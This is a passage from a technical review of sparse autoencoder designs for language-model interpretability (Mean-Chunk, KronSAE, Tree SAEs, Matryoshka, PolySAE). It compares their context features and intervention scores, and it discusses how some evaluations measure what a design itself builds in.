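Some of the other features may have no clear meaning, so they can't all be counted as surface features. Context variants are also hard to classify in the census. Ten strong examples of "the in topology" all contain "the", so a judge could reasonably decide that either the word or the topic explains them. The temporal SAE's low score is also weaker evidence against it than it appears, because only about 200 of its sampled features would come from the part reserved for shared information.

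Mean-Chunk features also depended less on particular words. The team rewrote passages in which someone changes a plan, removing cues such as "wait" but keeping the change. Mean-Chunk's feature detected 66% of these passages, while the features from the two token-level dictionaries detected less than 5%. Cross-Chunk was best at matching passages from the same document that shared few words. It ranked the right passage in its top five 77% of the time, compared with 64% for the temporal SAE.

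These results show that a model's activations contain context information that a dictionary can represent without tying it to a word. They can't show whether "the in physics" is the sum of a physics direction and an ordinary "the", because a chunk-level SAE gives one description to the whole passage. A useful next step would be to subtract the direction of a chunk-level physics feature from the activations at "the" in physics papers and check whether the remainder looks like an ordinary "the".

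### Finding what the design assumes

A dictionary built from factors will tend to produce factors, whether or not the model has them. In KronSAE, features in the same group had more strongly correlated activations than features in different groups even when the weights were random, because features in a group share detectors. Training increased the correlation, so the model's activations also contributed to it, but the correlation with random weights shows how much comes from the design.

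Some of the scores also measure properties that the methods were designed to produce. Cao and colleagues measured how many parent and child pairs satisfied their two conditions, and Tree SAEs did best by a wide margin. But the gating rule guarantees one of those conditions for every pair in the tree, and they chose the loss to encourage the other. One of Jin and colleagues' scores measures the similarity between directions, which C²R and OrtSAE both penalise.

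Artificial data could provide a control. Kurochkin and colleagues tested KronSAE on artificial data with groups of correlated features, which they expected to suit it, and it recovered the groups better than a TopK SAE did. A stricter control would use two data sets, one in which 2,000 directions are sums of 90 and another in which they are unrelated. A design that gave similar results on both could not be used to test for composites.

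The other safeguard is to check features against the language model's behaviour, which the papers did to different extents. Kurochkin and colleagues report no interventions. Cao and colleagues measured how well the model predicts text when it runs on the reconstructed activations, which shows that the reconstruction keeps the information but not that the SAE has divided it correctly. Jin and colleagues ran two tests that alter selected features and measure the effect on classifiers that read the model's activations. For removing a misleading association, BatchTopK scored 0.035, C²R 0.105 and Matryoshka 0.117. For changing one concept without affecting others, the scores were 0.005, 0.023 and 0.037. Reducing overlap between features thus made them more useful for targeting a concept, and Matryoshka did best on both tests despite its slightly worse reconstruction.

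Wang and colleagues added the direction of a single feature to the model's activations as it generated text, and had a judge rate whether the text moved towards the concept and stayed coherent. Mean-Chunk's features had the highest average score. This is evidence that the directions affect the output, but the test did not compare a variant with its parts.

PolySAE would make that comparison fairly easy. One could set λ₂ and λ₃ to zero in a trained dictionary, retrain only the directions d_i, and record the tokens on which the model's predictions get worse. If they got worse only on a few combinations, such as "the" before certain physics nouns, those would be the combinations that a sum of directions can't adequately capture.
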